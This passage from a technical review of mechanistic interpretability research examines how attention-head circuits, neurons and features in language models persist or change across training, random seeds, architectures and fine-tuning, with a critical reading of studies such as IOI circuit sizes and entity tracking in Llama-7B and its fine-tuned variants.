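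OpenCoder has a short side branch in which the learning rate decays, and turnover slowed there for all 169 constructs. But the training data changed at the same time, so the slowdown can't be attributed to the learning rate alone. To separate the effect of the learning rate from displacement, Wilam proposes training one model twice on the same corpus, once with a constant rate and once with a decaying one, and saving checkpoints from the start. If turnover fell sharply only in the second run, at a point when both runs were learning equally fast, the learning rate would be the likely cause. If turnover followed the amount still being learned in both runs, that would support displacement.

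### Circuits that reorganise after grokking

Researchers can time the reorganisation in small models that have fully learned an arithmetic task. In grokking, a model first memorises its training examples and much later, quite suddenly, starts to answer new ones correctly. Truong (2026), in *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, trained one-layer transformers on addition and multiplication modulo 59, with 32 random seeds for each task.

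Models that learn these tasks represent numbers as waves, and the frequencies they use help identify the circuit. Truong compared the frequencies in each model's token embeddings during training with those at the end of the same run. In every run, the frequencies kept changing after test accuracy had jumped. From that point, the models took a median of 350 steps to complete half of the remaining change and 1,250–1,850 steps to complete 90%.

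The embedding frequencies are only a proxy for the whole circuit, and comparing each run with its own final state guarantees that the change appears to finish. The cause is also unlikely to be the same as in the two-layer theory, because Truong's models trained on the entire training set at every step, which removes the noise from random sampling. Their strong weight decay could instead have kept simplifying a solution after it already worked. A model can therefore reorganise for more than one reason while its accuracy stays stable.

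### Neurons that persist

Other studies find neurons that persist. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* that 1–5% of neurons were "universal", meaning that they consistently activated on the same inputs as neurons in separately trained models. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed such neurons through training in five GPT-2 Small models. Universal neurons made up 4.7% of all neurons at 100,000 steps and 5.7% at 300,000. More than 80% of them were still universal at the later checkpoints, and more than 90% in the last two layers.

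This measure counts a neuron as persistent if it still has a close match in another model. A neuron could therefore change what it detects and remain universal by matching a different neuron. Nandan and colleagues also report that removing all the non-universal neurons, about 95% of the total, barely affects predictions, which is surprising enough to need replication. Even if it replicates, the result does not contradict Wilam's, because it concerns neurons selected for being reproducible, whereas a construct's carriers include thousands of neurons that there is much less reason to expect to have a fixed function.

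Choosing neurons by their estimated effect on the output also leaves it unclear whether the same neurons persist. Wilam cites two such studies with opposite results. *Deconstructing Pre-training* (2026) found that, for 906 facts in OLMo-7B, the top 1% of neurons overlapped by at most 10.2% between checkpoints tens of thousands of steps apart. Yao and colleagues' agreement circuit shrank from 555 neurons to a few dozen, most of which then stayed in the circuit. A small core of neurons may persist while a broader ranking keeps changing, but the studies' tasks and models differ too much to be sure.

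### How a stable feature can have changing neurons

The clearest evidence for persistence concerns features. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that represents something, such as a plural subject, and usually involves many neurons. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. A crosscoder learns a single dictionary shared by several checkpoints.

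Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, fitted crosscoders to the middle layers of Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B. They estimated how much removing each feature would harm subject–verb agreement at each checkpoint, and divided that effect by the total over the checkpoints:

$$\text{share}_c = \frac{|\text{effect}_c|}{\sum_{c'} |\text{effect}_{c'}|}$$

In Pythia, the most important features were mostly shared between the checkpoints at 4 billion tokens, when accuracy had levelled off above 90%, and 286 billion tokens. For example, a detector of plural nouns for people had 2% of its effect at 1 billion tokens, 68% at 4 billion and 30% at 286 billion. But a detector of prepositions had 99% of its effect at 286 billion tokens, and many other features had almost all of theirs at either 4 billion or 286 billion. Because the measure ignores sign, a feature that switched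 from helping to hurting would also count as shared.

A feature can persist while the neurons that produce it change, because several neurons can write the same feature into the residual stream. Suppose neuron A adds 3 units along the plural direction and neuron B adds 2. Later in training, A adds nothing, B adds 1 and neuron C adds 4. Components that read this direction receive 5 units both times, although the largest contribution now comes from C instead of A.

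A feature's direction can also change, as long as the components that use it adjust. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) trained a series of sparse autoencoders on checkpoints of Pythia-410M, initialising each from the previous one. Many features' directions kept changing after their meanings had stabilised, as judged from the text that activated them most. Crosscoders allow for this by giving each feature a separate direction at every checkpoint. A feature that persists in a crosscoder therefore responds to similar text throughout, but its direction and neurons can change.

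This could explain Wilam's result, but it has not been demonstrated. Bayazit and colleagues studied grammar in the residual stream, while Wilam studied code in MLP neurons. Neither traced which neurons wrote a lasting feature at successive checkpoints.

The weights that turn the residual stream into token scores also change during training. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen et al., 2026) took Pythia-1B's final hidden state for "The keys to the cabinet" at step 1,000 and found that it favoured "is" with the output weights from that checkpoint but "are" with those from the end of training. Scores that pass through these weights, such as those for name-mover heads, can therefore change even if the head does not. But Pythia's output weights reorganised mainly in the first 0.4–1.1% of training, so this probably doesn't explain why head 4.6 of Pythia-160M stopped scoring as a name-mover about a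 tenth of the way through.

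## Models of different size, seed and architecture

Head indices do not correspond between separately trained models, so researchers have to compare the heads' roles, the number of heads a task needs, or the steps of the algorithm. It is also harder to isolate the causes of a difference, because two sizes of one model family usually start from different random weights, and models from two developers also differ in training data, tokenizer and much else.

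### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-parameter model

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) was an early test of circuit analysis at large scale. It studied Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads, about 36 times as many heads as GPT-2 small. The model was given exam questions with four options labelled A to D. The study covered only how the model gets from the right answer to the right letter, and left out how the model determines which answer is right.

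The smaller Chinchilla models could not reliably pick the right letter in multiple-choice questions. The 7B model did so 26% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, though it reached 32% when scored on the text of the answers. The 70B model scored 68% on letters. Even when the question only asked which option matched a given word fragment, only the 70B model beat chance. The small models therefore had no circuit for this task to compare with the large model's, and the study could only test whether the methods carried over to the large model.

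Across 128 multiple-choice prompts, Lieberum and colleagues measured how much each component directly raised the logit of the correct letter relative to the other three. 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) supplied 80% of the total positive contribution. When they replaced the outputs of all 45 with those from a prompt with a different correct answer, the model mostly switched to that prompt's letter.

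The attention patterns suggested roles for many of the heads. "Content gatherer" heads bring information from the text of the right answer to the final position. "Correct letter" heads use that information to attend to the matching label and raise that label's logit. Other heads spread their attention over all four labels, or always attend to the same letter. These roles roughly resemble those of the S-inhibition and name-mover heads in the IOI circuit.

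Lieberum and colleagues found it harder to establish what the correct-letter heads represent. They could compress the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance, and these dimensions seemed to encode an item's place in a list. If the dimensions encoded only that, the compressed heads should work with any labels, but they recovered only a third to a half of the loss when random capital letters replaced A to D. The model itself did badly with numbers as labels. Patching also showed, puzzlingly, that the two components with the largest direct contributions had a much smaller overall effect.

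The ability does not depend on size alone. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested much smaller models on an easier task, in which a sentence states an object's colour and the model must pick that colour from four options. Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, preferred the right letter 99.6% of the time, and exchanging three of its heads was enough to change its answer. This fits Lieberum and colleagues' suggestion that multiple-choice questions were rare in Chinchilla's training data. The count of three is not comparable with the earlier count of 45, which is the number of components needed to account for most of the direct contribution, not to switch the answer.

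### What changes with the random seed

Before attributing a difference between two models to their size or design, we need to know how much retraining alone would change a model. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five ways parts of two models could correspond.

| Correspondence | What the two models have in common |
|---|---|
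| Functional | Both have heads that do the same thing |
| Developmental | These heads form at a similar point in training |
| Positional | They are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth |
| Relational | They interact with other components in the same way |
| Configurational | They occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations |

Trott requires at least functional correspondence to call two circuits the same, and treats the other kinds of correspondence as further evidence. Functional and relational correspondence are close to what this report calls roles and connections.

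To try out the scheme, Trott tracked previous-token heads, which the paper calls "1-back" heads, through nine training runs of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. At 16 checkpoints, Trott measured how much attention each head gave to the preceding token in English stories. In each model, the strongest head's attention to that token rose sharply after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, whatever the seed. In larger models, the rise started slightly earlier and reached a higher peak. But the heads did not always form in the same layer. In the 14M model, they ended up in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

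The timing does agree across models, but less precisely than the correlations suggest. Trott reports an average correlation of 0.99 between the curves of different seeds and 0.95 between those of different sizes. Any two curves that start low, rise once and then level off will correlate strongly, even if they rise at somewhat different times. Trott also tracked only the strongest head at each checkpoint, so one head could replace another without affecting the curve, and did not test whether the heads affect the models' predictions.

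Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared every head, not just one type. They trained 26 configurations of GPT-style models, with 50 seeds each for models of two to eight layers and five seeds each for 12-layer models. For a head $h$ in run $m$, they looked for the most similar head in the same layer of each other run, and averaged:

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m} \max_{j}\; \text{sim}\!\left(A_h^{m}, A_j^{n}\right)$$

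$N$ is the number of runs, $A$ is a head's table of attention weights, and sim is the cosine similarity of two such tables, averaged over 100 prompts. A score of 1 means that every other run has a head with the same attention pattern. The score uses the best match in each other run, so the numbering of the heads does not affect it.

In an eight-layer model, average stability was about 1.0 in layer 1 but 0.70 in layer 5. Middle layers were generally the least stable, and the dip was larger in deeper models. Allowing matches from other layers raised the scores only slightly. The residual stream was more stable than the heads, as we would expect if different heads can write much the same information.

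Part of this pattern may come from the measure. Bali and colleagues also found that heads within an early or late layer tend to resemble each other, while those in middle layers are more distinct. A head that resembles all its neighbours will have a close match in any run, even if nothing specific to it has survived. The scores also fell sharply with longer prompts, so the 0.70 depends partly on prompt length.

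Their result on training settings is more relevant to architecture. Switching the optimiser from Adam to AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient step, made heads substantially more stable across seeds. Two laboratories using the same architecture could therefore find that their heads differ in reproducibility because of a setting that may hardly affect the models' performance.

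### IOI in GPT-2 small and five retrained versions

We cannot tell from attention patterns whether retraining changes a task circuit. He and colleagues tested this for the IOI circuit by intervening on OpenAI's GPT-2 small and on five models of the same size that Stanford researchers had trained from different seeds.

The experiment used pairs of prompts that differ only in which name is repeated. At the last position of one prompt, the outputs of some heads were replaced with their outputs from the other prompt. The swap succeeds if the model then gives the other prompt's answer a higher probability than the original answer. The circuit size is the smallest number of heads whose swap succeeds on more than a chosen share of pairs, such as 90%.

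For each model, they tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 heads with the largest individual effects on 2,048 prompt pairs. They also tested all 144 heads individually and in every pair.

| Model | IOI accuracy | Success of best pair | Heads needed for over 90% | Heads needed for over 95% | Smallest set above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (OpenAI) | 99.6% | 46.6% | 3 | 4 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
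| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 96.3% | 2 | 2 | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 2 | 3 | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 2 | 2 | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 2 | 3 | 8.6, 10.0 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 95.6% | 2 | 2 | 8.7, 9.0 |

The three heads in OpenAI's model are S-inhibition heads in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found. These sets are much smaller than that 26-head circuit because the swap covers only the last position. Induction and duplicate-token heads act earlier in the prompt, so they cannot appear in these sets.

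The Stanford models trained on a different corpus from OpenAI's and scale attention differently in each layer, so the difference between three heads and two cannot be attributed to the seed alone. Only comparisons among the five Stanford models isolate the seed, and those models are fairly alike. In all five, exactly one pair of heads passes 90%, and it combines a layer-8 head with a head from layer 9 or 10. This could mean that each model has one head that steers and one that copies, but the swaps do not test the heads' roles.

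At the 95% threshold, two of the five models need a third head. This may only mean that the best pair succeeds 91% of the time instead of 96%, not that the circuit is different. Circuit size can also change this way within a single run. For seed 21, the best pair scored 95.8% halfway through training, then 93.7%, 94.4% and 94.0%, and finally 96.3%. Its circuit size at the 95% threshold therefore went from two heads to three and back to two, while IOI accuracy stayed above 98%.

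### How many interventions a claim needs

He and colleagues also worked out how much evidence a claim about circuit size requires. Suppose the best set of heads succeeds with probability $\mu$, and the claim is that some set of that size succeeds with probability above $\tau$. If a false claim may pass at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the time, the test needs on average at least

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\mu\log\frac{\mu}{\tau} + (1-\mu)\log\frac{1-\mu}{1-\tau}}$$

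interventions. When $\mu$ is close to $\tau$, the denominator is roughly proportional to $(\mu-\tau)^2$, so halving the gap makes the test about four times as expensive.

For seed 81, $\mu$ is 0.975 and $\tau$ is 0.9. With $\alpha$ at 5%, the minimum is about 70 interventions, and He and colleagues' test typically needed 391. For OpenAI's model, whose best set of three is at 0.905, just above the threshold, the minimum is about 21,000 and the test needed about 94,000. Most circuit studies use far fewer prompts. He and colleagues found that if a researcher tries every candidate set on 100 prompts and reports whether any passes, a claim that is wrong by half a percentage point is accepted 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, it is still accepted 16% of the time.

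Researchers can show that a few heads are enough by finding one set that works, but to show that this is the minimum, they have to rule out every smaller set. In models where He and colleagues tested every pair of heads, this took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions. They can therefore often give only a range for the size of the smallest sufficient set, such as three to five heads for IOI in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

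Exact circuit sizes are known for three Qwen2.5 models that all recall countries' capitals almost perfectly. At the 90% threshold, the 0.5B model needs three heads, the 1.5B model two and the 3B model three. The difference is clearer than the borderline one between the GPT-2 seeds, because the pair in the 1.5B model succeeds 97% of the time and no pair in the other two models reaches 90%. Circuit size therefore doesn't always grow with model size, although it tended to in the Pythia models. But each size has only one training run, so a new seed might change the order.

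These tests can show that a small set of heads is enough to switch a model's answer on a given kind of prompt. They don't compare what the heads in two models compute, so they can't show whether the models share an algorithm.

### Does grouped-query attention concentrate circuits?

In standard attention, each head computes its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, each head still computes its own queries, but several heads share one set of keys and values, called a key-value head. This saves memory when the model runs. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh argues that grouped-query attention also concentrates circuits, and that this matters more than the number of parameters.

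Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The tasks were IOI, continuing a repeated random sequence (induction), and completing facts such as "The capital of France is". For each task, Venkatesh removed heads one after another, most damaging first, until the model had lost 80% of its performance. The table gives the number of heads removed. For fact completion, it gives separate counts for the facts that each model knows and the facts that all three models in its family know.

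| Model | Separate key-value heads | IOI | Induction | Recall, own facts | Recall, shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 48 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 112 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Some of the Pythia figures behind the apparently large difference between the families do not describe circuits. Pythia-160M did worse than chance on the induction test, so it had no performance to lose. On factual recall, it lost 80% of its performance only after losing 135 of its 144 heads.

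A bigger problem is that each removal can affect more heads in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia. Removing a head in Pythia silences only that head, but in Qwen2.5 it silences a key-value head and the six or seven heads that share it. Six removals in Qwen2.5-1.5B can therefore affect up to 36 heads, more than the 22 that Pythia-1.4B loses on the same task. As a share of the available key-value heads, the removals for induction come to 11% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 5% in Qwen2.5-7B, against 6% in Pythia-1.4B and 3% in Pythia-6.9B. By this measure, Qwen's induction circuits are not more concentrated than Pythia's.

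IOI and factual recall are harder to explain this way, because a single removal was enough in every Qwen model. In the 1.5B and 7B models, however, the decisive head for both tasks was in layer 0, the first layer. One removal there silences a quarter or a half of the layer's values, which could disrupt the model's processing of any text, because all later layers build on layer 0's output.

As a control, Venkatesh removed a random head from a middle layer, which did no harm. This shows that not every removal breaks the model, but most removals in layer 0 still might, as results from another model suggest. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, removing five random layer-0 heads from OLMo 1B lowered accuracy on continuing series such as days and months by 57.5 percentage points on average. Removing the five layer-0 heads that looked most like successor heads lowered it by 80.5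 points.

After the removal, Qwen2.5-1.5B favoured the wrong name on IOI, and its logit difference fell from +1.37 to −1.03. General damage could explain this, even though a model that had simply stopped working might be expected to end up near zero. The wrong name occurs twice in the prompt, so a damaged model that only favours frequent words would also choose it. Better controls would be to silence the other key-value heads in layer 0 and to measure how much each removal harms predictions on ordinary text.

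General damage would also explain why the same head ranked first for both easy and hard facts in Qwen2.5, which Venkatesh takes as a sign that Qwen2.5's circuits are more stable than Pythia's. If the model can do very little without a head, that head will rank first for any set of facts.

Qwen2.5-0.5B is a partial exception. Its decisive head for IOI is in the last layer, so removing it cannot disrupt the processing of the input. This is the study's best evidence for a concentrated circuit, although one removal still silences seven of the layer's 14 heads. For factual recall in this model, the study's text gives eight removals but its table gives one. The claim that recall becomes concentrated in a single head somewhere between 0.5B and 1.5B depends partly on which number is right.

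The IOI test was also weak, because the three Pythia models started with logit differences of only 0.29 to 0.55, and a small disturbance could remove 80% of a difference that size. Other researchers, using their own prompts, measured differences of 3.56 in GPT-2 small and 4.00 in Pythia 1B.

He and colleagues, by contrast, found that no single head or pair of heads in Qwen2.5-0.5B, 1.5B or 3B could switch the answer on IOI 90% of the time. The retrained GPT-2 models, which use standard attention, needed only two heads. The tests differ, because He and colleagues swapped the outputs of individual heads at the last position and used instruction-tuned models. But if grouped-query attention concentrated the whole task into one head, we would not expect Qwen2.5 to need more heads than GPT-2. The concentration in Venkatesh's results may come largely from silencing values that several heads share.

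Even if Qwen's circuits are more concentrated, grouped-query attention may not be the reason. Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. How much the data alone matters is uncertain. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* describes retraining small Pythia models while leaving out or repeating the training samples that most influenced induction heads, at most 10% of the data. The heads formed later when these samples were left out and earlier when they were repeated, while random samples had no such effect. Many of the influential samples were repetitive text such as LaTeX and XML. But the heads eventually became about equally strong in all versions, so the experiment shows an effect on when heads form, not on how many a task needs. Isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require training otherwise identical models with and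 without shared keys and values, from several seeds each.

### The same task in three 1B models

For IOI, *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* examines the roles of heads rather than their number. Xu tested whether four types of head known from IOI in GPT-2 small also matter in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE 1B-7B.

Xu identified each type of head by its attention pattern. Xu counted a head as a name-mover if, at the last position, it attended more to the receiver's name than to the giver's, and as an S-inhibition head if it attended at least twice as much to the giver's name as to the receiver's. For previous-token and induction heads, Xu used the usual tests for those patterns. Xu then replaced the outputs of all the selected heads of one type with their averages. The table shows the resulting change, in percentage points, in the share of 500 prompts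 on which the model's top prediction was the right name.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover, top five | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition, top five | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Pythia depended most on its previous-token heads, OLMo on its S-inhibition heads and OLMoE on its name-movers. For comparison, Xu removed ten random sets of five heads from the same layers as the name-movers and S-inhibition heads. In OLMoE, removing the random sets matched to the name-movers lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points on average, so the 18-point drop from removing the name-movers is specific to those heads. The evidence for OLMo's name-movers is less convincing, because removing random sets lowered accuracy by 9.6 points.

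Removing the previous-token heads left Pythia's accuracy on the greater-than task unchanged, so its dependence on them was not general damage either. Its later heads also mattered more than the table suggests. Removing the name-movers alone raised accuracy by 7 points, but when Xu removed them together with the S-inhibition heads, accuracy fell by 53 points and the logit difference went from +4.00 to −0.47. Each group probably compensates in part for the loss of the other.

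One reason the attention patterns failed to pick out the important heads in every model is that where a head attends does not determine what it writes. If the top five "name-movers" include copy-suppression heads, the effects of removing all five could cancel out. In Pythia, copy-suppression heads suppress the repeated name, so they could instead be mistaken for S-inhibition heads. The copy score that Wang and colleagues used avoids mistaking copy-suppression heads for name-movers.

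The comparison also depends on the measure. On about 41% of prompts, OLMoE's top prediction was a function word or punctuation mark rather than either name, although it ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.6% of the time. Removing heads could therefore change its accuracy by changing how likely it is to produce a name at all. That may be why removing the previous-token heads raised accuracy by 26 points. Removing the S-inhibition heads barely changed accuracy but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. Judged by the logit difference, OLMoE uses S-inhibition heads too, and its algorithm looks more like GPT-2 small's than it does in the table.

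Xu repeated the procedure on greater-than, on series such as days and months, and on recalling which person lives in which city. Among the 12 combinations of task and model, no two had the same leading type of head with an effect of similar size. This is a strict test of agreement, because two models could rely on the same type of head to different degrees. In OLMoE, previous-token heads mattered most on all three of these tasks, though on greater-than their lead was only about a point. Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models may generally rely on such heads, but one model is not enough to establish this.

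It is also unclear whether architecture explains the differences, because each model comes from a single training run. Xu earlier found that different heads became induction heads in six runs of one small model. It is unknown whether a new seed can also change which type of head matters most.

Xu reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name on only 57% of IOI prompts, and concludes that models of its size cannot do the task. But the rate was 99.6% on 4,096 prompts in a study by He and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues also found a strong preference for the right name. Xu's low score is therefore probably due to the prompts or code. It does not directly undermine the results for the three larger models, which all preferred the right name almost every time. However, Xu could have run the same procedure on GPT-2 small to check whether screening by attention pattern recovers a known circuit.

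## Entity tracking before and after fine-tuning

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) found an entity-tracking circuit in a base model and tested the same attention heads in three fine-tuned versions. They concluded that fine-tuning improves a model's existing mechanism rather than replacing it. Their evidence is fairly good for the order of steps in the circuit, but weaker for which heads belong to it and what fine-tuning improved.

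### Seven boxes and four models

Entity tracking means keeping track of facts about the things a text mentions. Each prompt in this study puts seven objects in seven lettered boxes and then asks about one box:

"The key is in Box M, the coin is in Box R, the lamp is in Box T, … Box R contains the"

The right answer is "coin", and nothing moves between boxes. Prakash and colleagues adapted an older task in which the statements had the same form as the question ("Box R contains the coin"). They put the object first so that a model could not succeed just by finding the longest matching stretch of text and continuing it.

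The base model is Llama-7B. Vicuna-7B is Llama-7B fine-tuned on conversations that users had shared, and Goat-7B is Llama-7B fine-tuned with LoRA on arithmetic problems. FLoat-7B was fully fine-tuned on the same arithmetic data as Goat. Llama answered 66% of 500 prompts correctly, and Vicuna answered 67%. Both arithmetic models answered 82% correctly, even though arithmetic has no obvious connection with boxes.

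### The circuit in Llama-7B

A node in this circuit is an attention head at one token position, so a head that works at two positions counts twice. Prakash and colleagues left all the MLP layers in place and searched only among heads. They ran path patching on 300 prompts, with corrupted prompts that had different objects, labels and questions. They worked backwards from the output to pick 90 nodes, then dropped those that contributed less than 1% to the circuit's performance. The remaining 72 nodes involve 67 of the model's 1,024 heads.

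| Group | Nodes | Position where the heads act | What they mainly attend to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | The box's letter in its statement | The rest of that statement |
| Position detectors | 20 | The box's letter in the question | The same letter in the statement |
| Position transmitters | 7 | The last token | The letter in the question |
| Value fetchers | 40 | The last token | The right object |

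In the example, structure readers at the first "R" collect information about the statement "the coin is in Box R". Position detectors at the second "R" attend to the first and copy information about the statement's position in the list. Position transmitters carry this to the last token, "the", where it shapes the queries of the value fetchers. The value fetchers attend to "coin" and copy it directly to the output, so the word doesn't have to pass through the box's letter.

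### Llama's circuit in the fine-tuned models

Prakash and colleagues then kept the same 72 nodes in each fine-tuned model and replaced each remaining head's output with its average. They defined faithfulness as the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's, with no corrupted baseline. As a control, they built ten random circuits with the same number of heads at each position.

| Model | Full model | Llama's circuit | Random circuits | Transfer faithfulness |
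|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

The Llama circuit does transfer, since random circuits of the same size get almost nothing right. But its score of 0.89 in Goat overstates how much of Goat's improvement it explains. Even if the circuit were no more accurate in Goat than in Llama, it would score 0.66/0.82, or 0.80. Goat's accuracy is 16 points higher than Llama's, while the circuit's accuracy rises by 7 points in Goat and 6 in FLoat.

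The test also keeps all of each head's outgoing connections, which makes high transfer easier. The result is therefore evidence that the components persist, but not that their individual connections do.

### What the heads pass on

Prakash and colleagues used desiderata-based component masking (DCM), a method by Davies and colleagues, to find out what each group of heads contributes. DCM is a form of activation patching in which researchers design each alternate prompt so that the model's answer should depend on what information the heads carry.

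In a shortened example, the original prompt has the fork in Box X, the bell in Box Y and the ring in Box Z, and the question is about Box X. The alternate prompt has the hat in Box A, the drum in Box B and the vase in Box C.

| If the heads carry | The alternate prompt asks about | The patched model should answer | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object itself | Box B | drum | The drum is the alternate prompt's answer |
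| The box's letter | Box Y | bell | The bell is in Box Y in the original |
| The object's position | Box C | ring | The vase comes third, and so does the ring |

Trying every combination of heads would take too long, so DCM learns which ones to patch. Each head $h$ gets a mask value $W_h$, which is 1 if the head keeps its own output and 0 if it takes the output from the alternate prompt. Gradient descent then minimises

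$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\text{logit}_{\text{target}} + \lambda \sum_h (1 - W_h)$$

The first term favors masks that produce the predicted answer. The second adds a small penalty for every patched head ($\lambda = 0.01$), so a head stays in the set only if patching it helps. This method can find heads that have an effect only in combination, which patching heads one at a time would miss.

All 40 value fetchers carried the object. Five of the seven position transmitters and 14 of the 20 position detectors carried its position. The structure readers fit none of the three tests, so their name is based on their attention patterns.

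Patching the same heads in the fine-tuned models gave the same pattern of roles. The position heads performed about as well in Vicuna and Goat as in Llama, and better in FLoat. The value fetchers performed better in all three fine-tuned models than in Llama.

However, a further experiment suggests that the transmitters pass on more than position. Prakash and colleagues varied the alternate prompts to test how the model represents position. Irrelevant text before or after the list made little difference. The patched model gave the predicted answer 34–38% of the time in these cases, which is above the 14% expected from random choice among seven objects but still less than half. An extra box statement at the start lowered the rate to 25%, as we would expect if the model counts statements from the beginning. Changing "is in" to "is not in" lowered it to 18%, so the signal also depends on the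 statement's content.

### Copying activations from one model into another

Having found the same roles in all four models, Prakash and colleagues asked which step had improved. They introduced cross-model activation patching, which uses one prompt and two models:

1. Run Goat on a prompt and save the outputs of one group of heads, such as its value fetchers.
2. Run Llama on the same prompt, but overwrite the outputs of the heads with the same numbers with the saved ones.
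3. Let the rest of Llama compute as usual, and measure accuracy over many prompts.

Llama performed as well as Goat or FLoat when given the outputs of that model's value fetchers. The position transmitters' outputs also improved its performance substantially, but by less.

The experiment is good evidence that the heads' way of encoding information survived both LoRA and full fine-tuning. If fine-tuning had changed the encoding, the later parts of Llama could not have used the patched outputs.

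Copying activations from Goat into Llama is less informative about which heads improved. The outputs of Goat's value fetchers depend on Goat's earlier computations. Even if fine-tuning had left the value fetchers unchanged, a clearer position signal would have helped them attend to the right object, and copying their outputs would have carried that benefit into Llama. The gain from the position transmitters suggests that some of the improvement comes from earlier steps. *Weight Patching* (2026) argues more generally that patching activations between models shows where a signal flows once a component has written it, while patching weights helps to find the component that writes it. Copying only the value fetchers' weights from Goat into Llama would test whether those heads improved.

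The experiment also does not show which part of a head's output matters. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) patched the wave-like (Fourier) part of a fine-tuned model's activations into its base model, which raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Patching a small set of directions in which the two models differed raised it to 73.0%. If the researchers had patched the whole activation, they might have credited the Fourier part with a gain that came from other parts of the activation.

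Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, seem at first to contradict Prakash and colleagues. They used LoRA to fine-tune three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 12 behaviours, then gave each base model the keys and values that its fine-tuned version had computed for the prompt. Habits such as always answering in German mostly transferred, but skills such as extracting data records mostly did not.

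But this method replaces what later tokens read from the prompt, while the base model still produces the answer. In the box task, the two groups whose outputs improved Llama both act at the last token, where the model produces its answer. Both studies therefore fit the idea that a fine-tuned skill depends largely on computation at that point, although they used different tasks and models.

### The same circuit or a much larger one

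Prakash and colleagues also searched from scratch for circuits in Goat and FLoat. In both models, they found the same four groups, connected in the same order, but with 175 nodes instead of 72.

| Group | Llama | Goat | In both Llama and Goat | FLoat | In both Llama and FLoat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value fetchers | 40 | 68 | 27 | 68 | 27 |
| Position transmitters | 7 | 28 | 6 | 29 | 7 |
| Position detectors | 20 | 40 | 16 | 40 | 15 |
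| Structure readers | 5 | 39 | 5 | 38 | 5 |
| Total | 72 | 175 | 54 | 175 | 54 |

For Llama and Goat, the two measures of overlap are

$$\text{containment of Llama's circuit} = \frac{54}{72} = 0.75, \qquad J = \frac{54}{72 + 175 - 54} = 0.28$$

Because the circuits differ in size, the Jaccard similarity could not have exceeded 72/175, or 0.41. If the heads in Goat's groups had been chosen at random, the groups would have shared about four nodes with Llama's.

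Three-quarters of Llama's circuit recurs in Goat, but more than two-thirds of Goat's circuit is absent from Llama's. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) takes the study to show that fine-tuning strengthens the same underlying circuit, while *TuCo* (2025) cites it for the claim that fine-tuning creates additional circuits. Prakash and colleagues themselves write that fine-tuning inserts additional components into the circuit.

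The size difference is weak evidence for that claim, because much of it comes from the search settings. The search started with 90 nodes in Llama and 200 each in Goat and FLoat. For structure readers, it started with 5 in Llama and 40 in each of the other two, so Llama's circuit could not have contained more than five, however many the model uses. A fairer comparison would start with the same number of nodes in every model or apply the same cut-off to the nodes' effects.

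The larger circuits also work in models that were never fine-tuned on arithmetic. The table shows each model's accuracy when only the circuit in the left column remains.

| Circuit | In Llama | In Vicuna | In Goat | In FLoat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goat's | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| FLoat's | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| None removed (full model) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

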